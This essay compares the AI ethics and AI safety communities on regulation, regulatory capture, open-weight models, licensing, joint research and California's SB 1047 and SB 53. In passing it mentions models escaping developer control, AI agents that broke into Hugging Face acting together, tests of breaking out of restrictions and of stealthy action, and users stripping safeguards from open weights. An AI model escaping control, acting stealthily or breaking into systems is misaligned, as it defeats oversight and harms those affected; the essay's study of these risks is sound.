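Both communities want governments to restrain AI companies, but for different reasons. Many people in AI ethics fear that companies and governments will use AI to extend power they already hold, while many in AI safety fear that competition will push developers to build systems nobody can control, even if most developers would rather go slower.

### Companies that are already powerful

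The AI Now Institute's 2025 report *Artificial Power* argues that concentrated power is the main problem. Training large models takes more data, computing power and money than most companies have, so smaller AI companies depend on companies such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon for computers and often for access to customers. Employers and government agencies then use AI on people who cannot refuse it or challenge its mistakes.

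This argument doesn't require AI to work well, as the Dutch benefits scandal showed.

AI Now wants antitrust cases, bans on the most harmful uses of AI, and an end to relying on companies to evaluate their own systems. It considers worker organizing the clearest path, because employees can influence how their employers use AI. Others in AI ethics put more weight on liability, as Timnit Gebru does, or on refusing to use AI products at all.

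People who share this view still disagree about a lot. In *A Roadmap for Action*, AI Now criticizes part of its own field, complaining that "technically framed bias" is often as remote from people's lives as existential risk. AI Now's chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, separates real safety concerns from unsubstantiated claims about extinction and recommends established methods of risk assessment, according to AI Now Institute's *Featured Work*. Schneier wants the government to develop AI as a "public option" that competes with the companies, while AI Now prefers public innovation that doesn't put AI at the center.

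### Competition that no company can leave

People in AI safety more often blame competition. Suppose two labs can each test a new model for six months or release it immediately. If both test, each earns $8 billion. If only one tests, it earns $2 billion and its rival earns $10 billion. If neither tests, accidents and price cuts leave each with $5 billion. Each lab earns more by releasing immediately, whatever the other does ($10 billion instead of $8 billion, or $5 billion instead of $2 billion). Both therefore skip the tests and earn $5 billion each, although each would have earned $8 billion if both had tested.

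A promise to test won't solve this, because each lab gains by breaking it. A $4 billion fine for skipping the tests would, because a lab would then earn less by releasing immediately than by testing: $6 billion instead of $8 billion, or $1 billion instead of $2 billion, depending on what the other lab does. This is the basic case for compulsory testing, licensing and agreed limits. The same reasoning applies to countries, but no government above them can collect the fine, so they would need treaties.

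In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a co-author of the 2016 safety agenda, blames commercial incentives for a race to the bottom. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes five elements for a law: risk assessments, outside tests, evaluators inside the labs with the same access as employees, a limit on how fast AI builds better AI, and controls on the overall pace.

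Amodei also thinks competition can improve safety. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for the leading company and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Nobody outside Anthropic has measured which effect is larger.

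Many in AI safety find Amodei too confident. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Yoshua Bengio told Transformer in October that people who prioritize safety should leave the frontier companies.

Gebru and Torres's TESCREAL thesis traces AI safety partly to transhumanism, the belief that people can use technology to overcome human limits. The thesis can't explain disagreements about how fast to develop AI. Marc Andreessen has adopted the TESCREAL label, according to Prospect, but he wants AI development to go faster.

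Concentrated power and competition can both be dangerous, and a law against releasing untested products would help with either. But the two concerns can conflict over antitrust. Splitting one lab into three reduces its power but adds two competitors to the race, while an agreement among labs to slow down can look like a cartel. The two sides also disagree about China. Amodei opposes a pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. AI Now thinks talk of an arms race with China helps companies win public money and avoid scrutiny. Companies may well benefit from this talk whether or not China would slow down if the United States did.

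### What would count as regulatory capture

Critics in AI ethics often say that AI companies support safety rules to capture the regulators. The economist George Stigler, who formalized the theory of capture, thought regulation usually serves the industry it covers. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that AI is especially prone to capture because the technology changes quickly, a few companies hold most of the resources, and those companies know far more than the officials who supervise them. Even without bribery, a regulator who needs a company's help to understand its models may come to see the risks the way the company does.

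Companies can capture a regulator by preventing rules or by shaping them. The usual accusation against AI safety is that companies shape rules by frightening lawmakers with warnings of extinction, and the lawmakers respond with rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow.

Showing regulatory capture requires evidence that a company changed a rule from what lawmakers would probably have done otherwise, and that the change served the company at the public's expense. Meetings with senators are not enough to show this, and a company can support a rule that is good for everyone.

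*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) identified 249 instances of capture. The most common arguments in them were that regulation stifles innovation and creates red tape, and that the national interest is at stake. Extinction was not among the leading arguments. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, the researchers also found large political donations, officials who owned shares in companies they regulated, and former policymakers who went to work for AI companies. Counting arguments doesn't show which ones changed a law, but it suggests that fear of extinction is not the industry's main lobbying tool.

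The industry's spending and lobbying also suggest that companies don't mainly want heavy regulation as protection from competitors. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) reported that Leading the Future, a campaign group that supports lighter regulation, planned to spend $125 million on the 2026 elections. Anthropic pledged less than a sixth of that to a group that backs safety rules. In Europe, according to Schneier, large American companies asked lawmakers to exempt their general-purpose AI from the strictest rules.

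In *AI's False Gods* (2025), AI Now claims that existential fears have done as much as anything to prop up and accelerate the industry. That could still be true if the fears attracted investors rather than changed laws, but the claim would then be about hype rather than regulatory capture.

Opponents of regulation also make the accusation of regulatory capture. *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI* reports that a leaked draft of the order blamed state AI laws on a "fear-based regulatory capture strategy". The draft's targets included SB 53, a California law that requires AI companies to disclose information about catastrophic risks. Gebru uses the same accusation to argue for enforcing existing laws. Since the accusation can support either more regulation or less, it is more useful to look at what a company asks for.

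### Anthropic's leaked draft bill

In October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating confidentially in Congress. The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control.

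Even then, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, points out that the court would have to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

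Under Anthropic's draft, independent evaluators would check the models, but they could certify themselves and take payment from the labs, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. The draft set no standards for evaluators and gave the Commerce Department no power to add them later. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July, did set such standards.

The draft would also preempt, or override, state rules on matters such as incident reporting, and would stop states from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. It would leave state child safety and civil rights laws alone. Preemption can outweigh everything else in a bill. In July, Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) called another proposal, the Great American AI Act, the best federal framework so far, but concluded that its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good as written.

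Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft bill put some of the company's existing ideas into legal language and left out others that were too new. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his reply at length. Cimino said the damage thresholds came from California law and that courts should guard against abuse of the power to halt a model. He also promised to narrow the preemption. Mowshowitz answered that a court has time to weigh costs and benefits when the danger is a faulty workplace, but that some AI accidents may be impossible to undo. He wants the government to act first and let the company challenge the decision quickly afterward.

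The draft is good evidence that Anthropic put its own interests into a safety proposal. It is weaker evidence for the usual claim that large companies shut out small ones, because OpenAI and Google would have gained the same protection from the government as Anthropic. Hashim thinks Anthropic was mainly protecting itself from an administration that had already targeted it. He also considers the draft's provisions on security, models that escape, and AI that automates AI research better than those in the FRONTIER Act. Congress has not adopted the draft, so it was at most an attempt at capture.

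In a December 7 post, which the Chinese news site Ifeng translated in *Anthropic CEO Amodei to Push Personally for US AI Guardrails* (2026), Amodei admitted that Anthropic should not have presented the text as if it were a complete bill and that the preemption clause was too broad. He said that federal rules should mostly be a minimum that states can exceed. He also said that Anthropic would support all five elements of his November proposal, which can be checked against its lobbying on the next bills.

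### Sincere warnings that also pay

Amodei, like Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn, can believe his warnings and still profit from them, and the fact that he profits doesn't show that the warnings are wrong.

A sincere proposal can still be bad, because people easily persuade themselves that what helps their company also helps the public. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, published in the conservative National Review, Terry (2026) writes that Amodei wants the government to impose his own rules on every frontier company, and that the idea was coolly received outside Anthropic.

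A rule that slows every lab down can favor the one in the lead. If every lab had to wait three months before using a much stronger model to build the next one, the leading lab would lose three months. But a rival two months behind would have to wait just as long after finishing its own model, so it would stay two months behind and could not catch up by skipping the wait. The rule may still be worth having if the extra time makes an accident less likely.

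### Open-weight models

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. When a company publishes them, anyone with enough computing power can run and modify the model. This appeals to people who worry about concentrated power, because outside researchers can examine the model without the company's permission and customers don't depend on one supplier. It alarms people who worry about misuse, because users can remove the safeguards, the developer can't recall the copies, and evaluators inside the lab can't see what outsiders do with them.

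*An open letter to Dario* (Gold, 2026) proposed requiring companies to publish the weights of every model they offer to the public. Gold, a software engineer who helped launch the social network Bluesky, argued that this would slow development more than Amodei's plan would. It might, because a company would have less reason to spend billions on a model that its rivals could copy on the day of release.

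But Gold's rule would not cover models that companies use only internally. A company could keep its best model private and use it to build the next one, which would leave the public with less access and the company with more power. The rule could also make releases more dangerous. Bullock describes the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, announced in April, as unprecedented. Under Gold's rule, Anthropic could not have offered Mythos to the public without also giving it to criminals. Defenders would have had it too, but a small hospital may take months to fix a flaw that an attacker can exploit in a day.

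Openness also spreads less power than it seems to. AI Now's point about computers applies here, since a start-up that downloads a very large model may still have to rent machines from Amazon or Microsoft to run it.

Whether to publish a model probably depends on the model. Publishing it adds little danger if attackers can already download one that is nearly as good, but a great deal if it is the first that can help an amateur make a biological weapon. Companies could keep such dangerous models closed and still let independent researchers study them. But someone would have to decide which models are too dangerous to publish, and critics of corporate power don't want the companies to make that decision.

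### Licensing

One solution is to require a government license for the most capable models. This could restrain large companies or protect them, depending on who needs a license. Suppose tests and lawyers cost every licensed developer $10 million a year. A company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of it, but a start-up with $20 million would spend half. Schneier warned that expensive rules could preserve the leading companies' position in this way.

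Lawmakers could exempt start-ups by requiring licenses only for models that cost more than, say, $1 billion to train. The burden would then fall on the companies that critics most want to restrain. But as training methods improve, a cheaper model may eventually be just as dangerous, so the regulator would need the power to change the threshold. Companies could then lobby the regulator over where to set it.

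A license also lets officials punish a company they dislike. Mowshowitz says that in practice the government has already acted first and argued later, in a "terrible ad hoc fashion", with Anthropic's Fable 5 model. A formal procedure with a quick appeal would protect against such abuse better than having no rules.

Governments could license the evaluators as well as the developers. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) proposes private regulators that sell their services to AI companies under government supervision. Officials might then oversee five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies. *Regulatory Markets* concedes that the private regulators could help their customers cheat. This weakness was worse in Anthropic's draft, because its evaluators needed no license. Bullock expected them to compete by offering the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. An evaluator who wants the same client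 next year has a reason to be lenient, even if no payment depends on the result. The government could avoid this by choosing the evaluator and charging the lab a fee.

Capture can also make rules too strict. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that lawyers, media companies, universities and health care providers might use a central regulator to protect themselves from AI. AI Now would probably regard some of this lobbying as workers defending their jobs. Whether the lobbying counts as capture depends partly on whether the restrictions it seeks would also protect patients and clients.

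### Rules made in rich countries

Most of the people in these disputes live in rich countries, and so do most of the officials they lobby. In *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Gwagwa and Mollema (2024) argue that without a global forum, rich countries and their companies will decide what counts as an AI harm for everyone else. They call one result "cultural imposition", in which poorer countries have to adopt foreign systems and rules, along with the values built into them. Another is "hermeneutical injustice", in which people suffer a wrong that others fail to understand because accepted ways of thinking leave out their experience.

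For example, they cite African scholars who warn that chatbots with a gender could impose new expectations on women in African communities, much as colonial rule eroded indigenous women's rights. An audit that compares error rates for men and women would not detect this.

Gwagwa and Mollema direct the criticism at AI safety too. They argue that people's idea of the worst case, such as a superintelligence that destroys the world to make paper clips, depends on how their culture understands intelligence. Someone drawing on Ubuntu, a moral tradition from sub-Saharan Africa, might describe intelligence and its dangers differently. This is a fair point about which dangers people think of first, but a system that could kill everyone would threaten Senegal as much as California. The criticism is stronger when it concerns who makes the rules. If the United States and China agreed on limits for AI,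 most of the world would have to live under rules it had no part in making.

Gwagwa and Mollema both worked at Utrecht University in the Netherlands, itself a rich country, when they wrote their criticism of rich countries' influence. They want the United Nations to seek agreement on AI's main benefits and harms and on common standards, but they deliberately leave the detailed policies to others.

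Gwagwa and Mollema point out that many people in the global South cannot afford to develop their own models. A ban on publishing model weights would make them more dependent on foreign companies. If they can download a model, they can adapt it to local languages and needs, but it will still have learned mostly from other people's writing. In 2023 the Washington Post and the Allen Institute for AI examined a collection of 15 million websites used to train models from Google and Meta. Prospect reports that the leading sources included Google's patent database, Wikipedia, the New York Times and the Guardian.

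## Proposals for shared research

People who disagree about who should control AI can still work on the same problems. Researchers suggested ways to do this years before the public conflict of 2023, and several joint institutions have appeared since.

### The first attempts at reconciliation

Baum (2016) argued that nobody had to choose between working on today's AI and working on superintelligence, because some actions would address both. He developed the idea in detail in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018). He called the two sides "presentists" and "futurists", but thought the more important division was between "intellectualists", who develop AI for its own sake, and "societalists", who want it to benefit society. To illustrate, he rewrote a passage in which Kate Crawford had called fears of superintelligence a distraction.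 In his version, the distraction is "intellectual triumphalism", or celebrating AI purely as a scientific achievement.

Baum suggested three joint projects for societalists:

- Norms: persuade AI researchers that their work's effects on society are part of their job. Baum would start with today's systems because researchers already care about them, and he expected the norm to last until more powerful systems arrived.
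- Technical research: work on problems that arise in AI of any kind, such as those in Amodei and colleagues' 2016 agenda. Amodei said that people from both factions had praised it.
- Policy: regulate today's AI, which would also give officials and legal scholars the expertise to regulate later systems.

Baum's new division does little to settle the dispute that followed, since Timnit Gebru and Geoffrey Hinton are both societalists. His expectation about norms has partly come true. For example, Gebru responded to the break-in at Hugging Face, but the break-in did not make her worry about superintelligence.

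In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) called the divide a mistake. They argued that people worried about the distant future should care about today's policies and collaborations because these could affect what happens later, and that people worried about the present could use the other side's forecasts and contingency plans. A trade union, for instance, could use a forecast of which jobs AI will take over to negotiate retraining before the layoffs begin.

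Prunkl and Whittlestone thought both proposals were mainly a response to the hostility between the camps. Their own four dimensions imply that "near-term" and "long-term" are poor categories for reconciling them.

### Backing the same measure for different reasons

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, made a more practical proposal. They borrowed the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law, in which people support the same rule without agreeing on why. The countries behind the Universal Declaration of Human Rights reached an agreement of this kind. Stix and Maas recommend it when a disagreement is unlikely to end soon and a practical problem is urgent.

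Ethics and safety researchers could both support a certification scheme with specific safety tests. Suppose a law required AI agents to pass two tests before they could be sold to employers, one for unequal treatment of job applicants and one for breaking out of their restrictions. Even if they disagreed about the risk of extinction, an ethics researcher could support the law to protect applicants, and a safety researcher could support it because regulators would gain practice in testing dangerous systems.

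The principle that "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development" would not qualify, because both researchers could sign it and then demand opposite things, and a company could sign it without changing anything. Baum suggested that general wording, such as "choose the AI design that is more beneficial to society", would help a policy survive changes in technology. That example would survive because it requires nothing specific, so it fails for the same reason.

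Stix and Maas saw room for agreement in four areas: publishing research that others could misuse, military AI, disinformation, and tools that let authorities covertly shape what people believe. On the last, an ethics researcher might worry about surveillance by companies and governments today, while a longtermist might worry that a future government could use such tools to make its values permanent. Both could support a law requiring owners to disclose how the tools work.

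The historical evidence for the proposal is weaker. Stix and Maas point out that biologists and lawyers agreed on standards for genetic engineering at Asilomar, California, in 1975, and that technical and social scientists who jointly opposed missile defenses prepared the way for a 1972 arms treaty. In nanotechnology, by contrast, a public quarrel between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley in 2003 left people with a caricature of the field. These cases suggest that experts have more influence when they are united. But Stix and Maas do not describe the successful groups as former opponents who had reconciled, so the cases provide little evidence about whether AI's two communities could reconcile.

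They also admit that such agreements can break easily. In the certification example, the coalition might split as soon as a company wanted to publish the weights of an agent that had passed both tests. And if the two sides settle quickly on one policy, they may never have the discussion that would have led both to prefer a different one.

### A map of 3,555 papers

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked for the cooperation described in these proposals. They collected 1,775 ethics papers (everything FAccT and AIES published from 2018 to July 2025) and 1,780 safety papers from an existing collection, 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

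They scored each paper from 1 to 4 on two scales. "Engagement" measures how directly a paper discusses the other field's positions or the conflict between the fields. A paper gets a 1 if it never mentions the other field, a 2 if it cites that field in passing, and a 4 if it is mainly about that field. "Integration" measures how far a paper combines the two fields' concerns. A paper gets a 1 if it stays within its own field or treats the other only as an opponent, a 3 if it argues that an ethics problem is also a safety problem, and a 4 if it builds a method or proposal that serves both. Scores of 3 and 4 count as high, and the combinations of high and low scores on the two scales give four "modes of engagement". The table leaves out 19 papers whose full text was not online.

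| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 96.0% | 94.8% | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | 1.36% | 2.71% | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 1.19% | 2.14% | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 1.48% | 0.34% | 32 |

Disengaged papers make up 95.4% of the total. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but their scores don't measure intent. A paper on how to stop a robot from damaging itself while it learns has no particular reason to discuss AI ethics. The figure shows that the fields mostly ignore each other in print, not that they are hostile.

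Few of the papers openly confront the other field, but ethics papers are over four times as likely to do so as safety papers. One of the study's examples is Raji and colleagues' argument that people who fear losing control of AI assume that AI works. Safety papers mention ethics more often than ethics papers mention safety (40% against 25%), though usually only in passing.

A language model, GPT-6 Luna, scored the papers. To check it, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves: 172 that the model had first placed in the three rare modes and 100 random disengaged ones. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two raters agree no more often than expected by chance and 1 if they always agree. Kappa was only 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's reasons wherever the scores differed and changed their own scores when the reasons convinced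 them, which raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call this an independent check, but the second pair of numbers partly measures how persuasive the model was. The first pair is a better measure of the model's accuracy. Checking only 100 disengaged papers also makes it easy to miss rare misclassifications. If one in every 100 disengaged papers belonged under critical bridging, the number of bridging papers would rise from 59 to about 93. Bridging would still be rare, but the small differences between the modes are less reliable than the overall pattern.

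### Where the fields meet

The two fields engage with each other most often over whose values an AI system should follow. About 31% of bridging papers and the same share of confronting papers discuss moral reasoning, compared with 10% of disengaged papers. The pattern is similar for reward modeling, in which developers train one program to predict which answers people prefer and then use its predictions to train another. It appears in 25% of bridging papers and 38% of confronting ones, but only 10% of disengaged ones.

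Suppose a company trains a chatbot on people's ratings of its advice about caring for elderly parents. Some raters think children should take their parents in, and others prefer a nursing home. A bridging paper might propose a reward model that tracks both views. A confronting paper might reply that no single target can represent people who disagree this deeply, and that the company should not be the one choosing it.

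In February 2026, a half-day workshop in Paris called "Social Choice for AI Ethics and Safety" took up this kind of question (Pivato, 2026, *Call for participation*). Social choice theory is the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision.

Papers that engage with the other field almost never address technical robustness, which means keeping a system working when conditions change or someone attacks it. About a fifth of disengaged papers cover robustness against attacks, but none of the 59 bridging or 32 confronting papers do. Papers that engage with the other field also mention discrimination as a danger more often than disengaged papers do, but they less often offer a method for reducing it. These differences in how papers treat discrimination are too small to rule out chance.

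The scoring explains part of this pattern, because a paper counts as bridging only if it discusses the other field's positions, and people who write about algorithms seldom discuss anyone's positions. But robustness matters to both fields. When a hospital's patients change, a single experiment could test whether a diagnostic program still works, which safety researchers want to know, and whether it has become worse for some patients than for others, which ethics researchers want to know.

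### Five openings for joint work

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh then used a second model, GPT-6.1 Sol, to sort the arguments in the 163 papers outside the disengaged group into themes. They identified five opportunities for joint research from these themes.

The largest proposal is to work out what tests of AI can prove. About three quarters of the papers from each field raise this problem. Ethics researchers complain that many benchmarks lack a definition of what they measure. Safety researchers have found that a "probe", a tool meant to detect whether a model considers a statement true, may detect whether the statement contains a word like "not". Both groups worry about tests that measure the wrong thing, so they could write common standards for showing that a test measures what it is meant to measure.

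Researchers could also study safeguards that work against each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote a warning by Weidinger and colleagues that methods for reducing toxic speech can bias a model against marginalized groups. This can happen because abusive text often names the group it attacks, so a filter may learn to treat the name itself as a sign of abuse.

Suppose a company has 10,000 passages that mention a minority group, of which 1,000 are abusive. Its filter removes 900 of the abusive passages, but also 1,800 (20%) of the 9,000 harmless ones. It removes only 1% of harmless passages about everyone else. A chatbot trained on the remaining text will be less abusive, but it will also have learned less from ordinary writing by and about the minority, and an engineer who measures only abuse will miss that loss.

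Safeguards that protect people's rights can conflict with safety. Deleting users' conversations protects their privacy but may destroy records investigators need after a security breach. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a mathematical proof that training a model to be both private and robust is harder than training it to be either one alone. Researchers from both fields could work together to measure such trade-offs and identify who is worse off as a result, which neither field is likely to do alone.

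The third opportunity concerns open-weight models. Safety papers mostly discuss misuse, while some bridging papers also discuss who can afford to use the models and what happens to customers if a company changes its strategy. There are few technical solutions to these problems. One useful project would be to design safeguards that users can't easily remove, so that a hospital could download a capable model without criminals getting an unrestricted copy.

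A fourth proposal is to study many AI systems at once. Only six of the 163 papers do so, although both fields have reasons to. If hundreds of employers use hiring tools built on the same model, one flaw could shut an applicant out of all of them. One security hole could let an attacker control agents at every company that uses the model. The agents that broke into Hugging Face worked together, and testing a single agent might not have revealed what they would do as a group.

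Finally, researchers could study public oversight and the race between developers together. Among papers that bridge the two fields, a third of the safety papers discuss how regulators could get the knowledge and authority they need, but only one of the 21 ethics papers does. That is surprising, because accountability is a central subject of AI ethics. Papers from both fields largely agree that competition makes developers less careful, but they disagree about whether companies and countries could make credible promises to cooperate.

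Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not check this last analysis against human judgments. The model recorded papers disputing a danger or remedy in only about 17 of 1,254 cases, which seems low for a group that includes 32 confronting papers. The five opportunities are still worth pursuing because each rests on a problem that readers can judge for themselves.

### What joint institutions have produced

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) is the most ambitious attempt to join the fields. A committee under the computer scientist Stuart Russell started planning it in May 2024, after the Bletchley Park summit, according to CDAC Network, a humanitarian organization whose director sits on the association's council. The council also includes Margaret Mitchell, who had called the pause letter's priorities a privilege, and Gaia Marcus of the Ada Lovelace Institute. The association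 has more than 2,000 members, and Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI has become an affiliate.

The association held its first conference in Paris in February 2025 and ended it with a ten-point call to action. Center for AI Policy's *IASEAI '25* (2025), written by a safety advocate who attended, observed that most of the audience was already committed to AI safety. The second conference drew more than 800 researchers from 65 countries, according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm*. The program included human rights work, such as an index of AI and human rights that Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Safety & Ethics Presentation at UNESCO, Paris* describes.

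In July 2026 the association published 58 papers in its Proceedings of IASEAI Conference. They include a test of whether leading models can act stealthily, a proposed treaty against building superintelligence too early, a method for detecting bias in text and pictures, and a comparison of AI companies' environmental promises with their actual impact. The proceedings also include Roytburg and Miller's study of the divide.

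This is real output for a young organization, and few other venues would accept such a range. But most of the titles clearly belong to one field or the other, so the collection seems to put the two fields side by side more than it connects them. A better measure of success would be how many later papers have authors from both fields. Alex Turner's complaint that the association stayed silent on the ethics of AI suggests that including both fields in its name has not settled which issues it will speak out about.

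In the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at Bletchley Park, a large group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio summarizes the evidence on general-purpose AI. The January 2025 edition covers bias, privacy and job losses as well as biological weapons and loss of control, and the interim edition had already adopted Raji and colleagues' classification of products that don't work. The report has therefore put ethics research in front of officials who might have read only about catastrophe. It makes no policy recommendations, however, so people can accept its evidence and still disagree about every measure, whereas Stix and Maas proposed that people agree on measures despite their deeper disagreements.

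### Arguments against bridging

Joint research can hide a conflict over whether a technology should be used at all. Suppose the police want to buy facial recognition, and a joint team tries to make it equally accurate for everyone and hard to fool. Some ethics researchers think the police should not have the technology. If they join the team, they help improve something they oppose, and the question of whether to buy it may never come up. Crawford and Calo made a similar complaint in 2016.

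Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh accept much of this. They argue only for sharing research problems, and they doubt that merging the communities or their worldviews is possible or desirable. Two fields that work separately are less likely to make the same mistake. Confrontation can also raise questions that people avoid when they cooperate politely, such as whose evidence counts and who pays for it. Gebru's refusal to accept METR's review as a real audit raised such questions, whether or not she was right about METR.

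Another worry is that joint work will favor the side with more money. The Future of Life Institute's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2025) lists a grant of $1.85 million to the association, and a notice with the same title from July 2026 lists another of $1.95 million. The second is nearly four times what Humanity AI's shared fund gave AI Now or Gebru's DAIR Institute in May. The money is for general support rather than particular research, and nothing in the 58 papers suggests that the association excludes ethics topics. But it would be awkward for the association to criticize its funder's priorities, and an ethics researcher who wants a share of the larger budgets for safety has a reason to describe bias as a step toward catastrophe. Researchers could use accumulative risk, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest as a shared framework, either sincerely or to attract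 funding.

These objections are strongest against institutions that claim to speak for both fields. They matter less for a narrow study, such as one on toxicity filters. An ethics researcher can measure which groups a filter silences while a safety researcher measures how much abuse gets through, and they can publish both results without agreeing on whether AI could cause human extinction. If they still prefer different filters, readers can at least see what each is willing to give up.

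## Political alliances since 2024

Groups that disagree about research can still work together in politics if the same opponent threatens both. Suppose an ethics group has won a state law on biased hiring software, and a safety group has won one on dangerous models. Congress then considers a measure that would preempt both laws. Each group values its own law at $10 million and would have to spend $4 million to fight the measure. One group alone has a 30% chance of stopping it, while two together have an 80% chance.

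A group that fights alone can expect to gain only $3 million, less than it spends. But if the other group is already fighting, joining raises the chance of success by 50 percentage points, which is worth $5 million. Each group should therefore fight if it expects the other to, even if it cares nothing for the other's law. The measure's supporters can easily break such an alliance by exempting the hiring law. The ethics group then has no reason to fight, and the safety group has to fight alone or give up.

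### Who backed and who opposed SB 1047

The communities faced no such threat in 2024, when California's legislature debated SB 1047. State Senator Scott Wiener's bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test whether a model could cause a catastrophe, take reasonable precautions and be able to shut it down. *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely, 2024) explains that a catastrophe meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

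Most of the early support for California's SB 1047 came from AI safety groups. *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, a spring 2024 analysis by the state Senate Judiciary Committee, lists 41 supporters, including the Future of Life Institute, Redwood Research and student alignment groups. The only union body among them represents iron workers. All nine listed opponents were business associations, and neither list includes a civil rights organization.

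The bill's three sponsors were the Center for AI Safety's political arm, the youth organization Encode Justice, and Economic Security California. Economic Security California was more concerned about concentrated power, and argued that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled the computing power and large models that smaller companies needed. The spring version of the bill would have made cloud companies and leading developers publish their prices and stop favoring some customers over others.

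Support for SB 1047 had broadened by September. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and more than 120 actors and producers asked Governor Gavin Newsom to sign the bill, according to the National Organization for Women's *Hollywood A-listers are joining the fight over a California AI bill*. The women's organization also asked him to sign. A forum post by supporters, *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*, also lists California's labor federation, the Latino Community Foundation and the family group Parents Together as supporters. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reported that Geoffrey Hinton and staff at leading AI companies had signed a statement of support.

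Their employers mostly disagreed. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and so did the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Anthropic asked for major changes and eventually judged the bill good on balance.

The clearest objection based on present harms came from a politician, Zoe Lofgren. Democrats on the House Science Committee (2024) published a letter to Wiener in which Lofgren, their senior member, called the bill "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" and said it largely ignored discrimination, misinformation, deepfakes, environmental damage and job losses. She cited a paper by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues to argue that there was little evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. Lovely points out that Lofgren represents much of Silicon Valley, has taken hundreds of thousands of dollars from technology and venture capital companies, and has a daughter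 on Google's legal team. These ties are a reason to examine her argument closely, but they don't show that it is wrong.

In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) wrote that the bill was about dangers such as new pathogens and attacks on the power grid, regardless of one's views on the risk of human extinction. California's legislature considers bills one at a time, and he listed nine others on subjects such as deepfakes, election advertising and automated decisions. Some of the companies fighting SB 1047 also opposed those bills.

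Wiener's answer works for deepfakes, since Newsom signed several bills on them, but it is weaker for discrimination. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the lawmaker most closely associated with that issue, wrote AB 2930, which would have required companies to assess the effects of automated decision tools. The bill died in the legislature that August. Bauer-Kahan had meanwhile helped add whistleblower protections to SB 1047, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024).

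Newsom's veto of SB 1047 used an argument that many AI ethics researchers would recognize. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that the bill did not consider whether a system made critical decisions, used sensitive data or operated in a high-risk setting. A coalition against the bill had called the dangers it addressed "entirely theoretical" and quoted research saying that language models cannot acquire new skills by themselves, according to *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. People who wanted fewer rules could now use arguments that AI ethics researchers make to get rules for existing products.

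### California's next round

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener wrote a milder bill, SB 53. According to a California State Senate press release, SB 53 turned the companies' voluntary safety commitments into law. This time consumer and digital-rights groups joined the campaign. StateScoop's *Advocacy groups urge Newsom to sign California's AI bill* reports that the Center for Digital Democracy and the Center for AI and Digital Policy were among the signers of a joint letter. The signers argued that regulators had waited too long to act on social media and should not repeat the mistake with AI.

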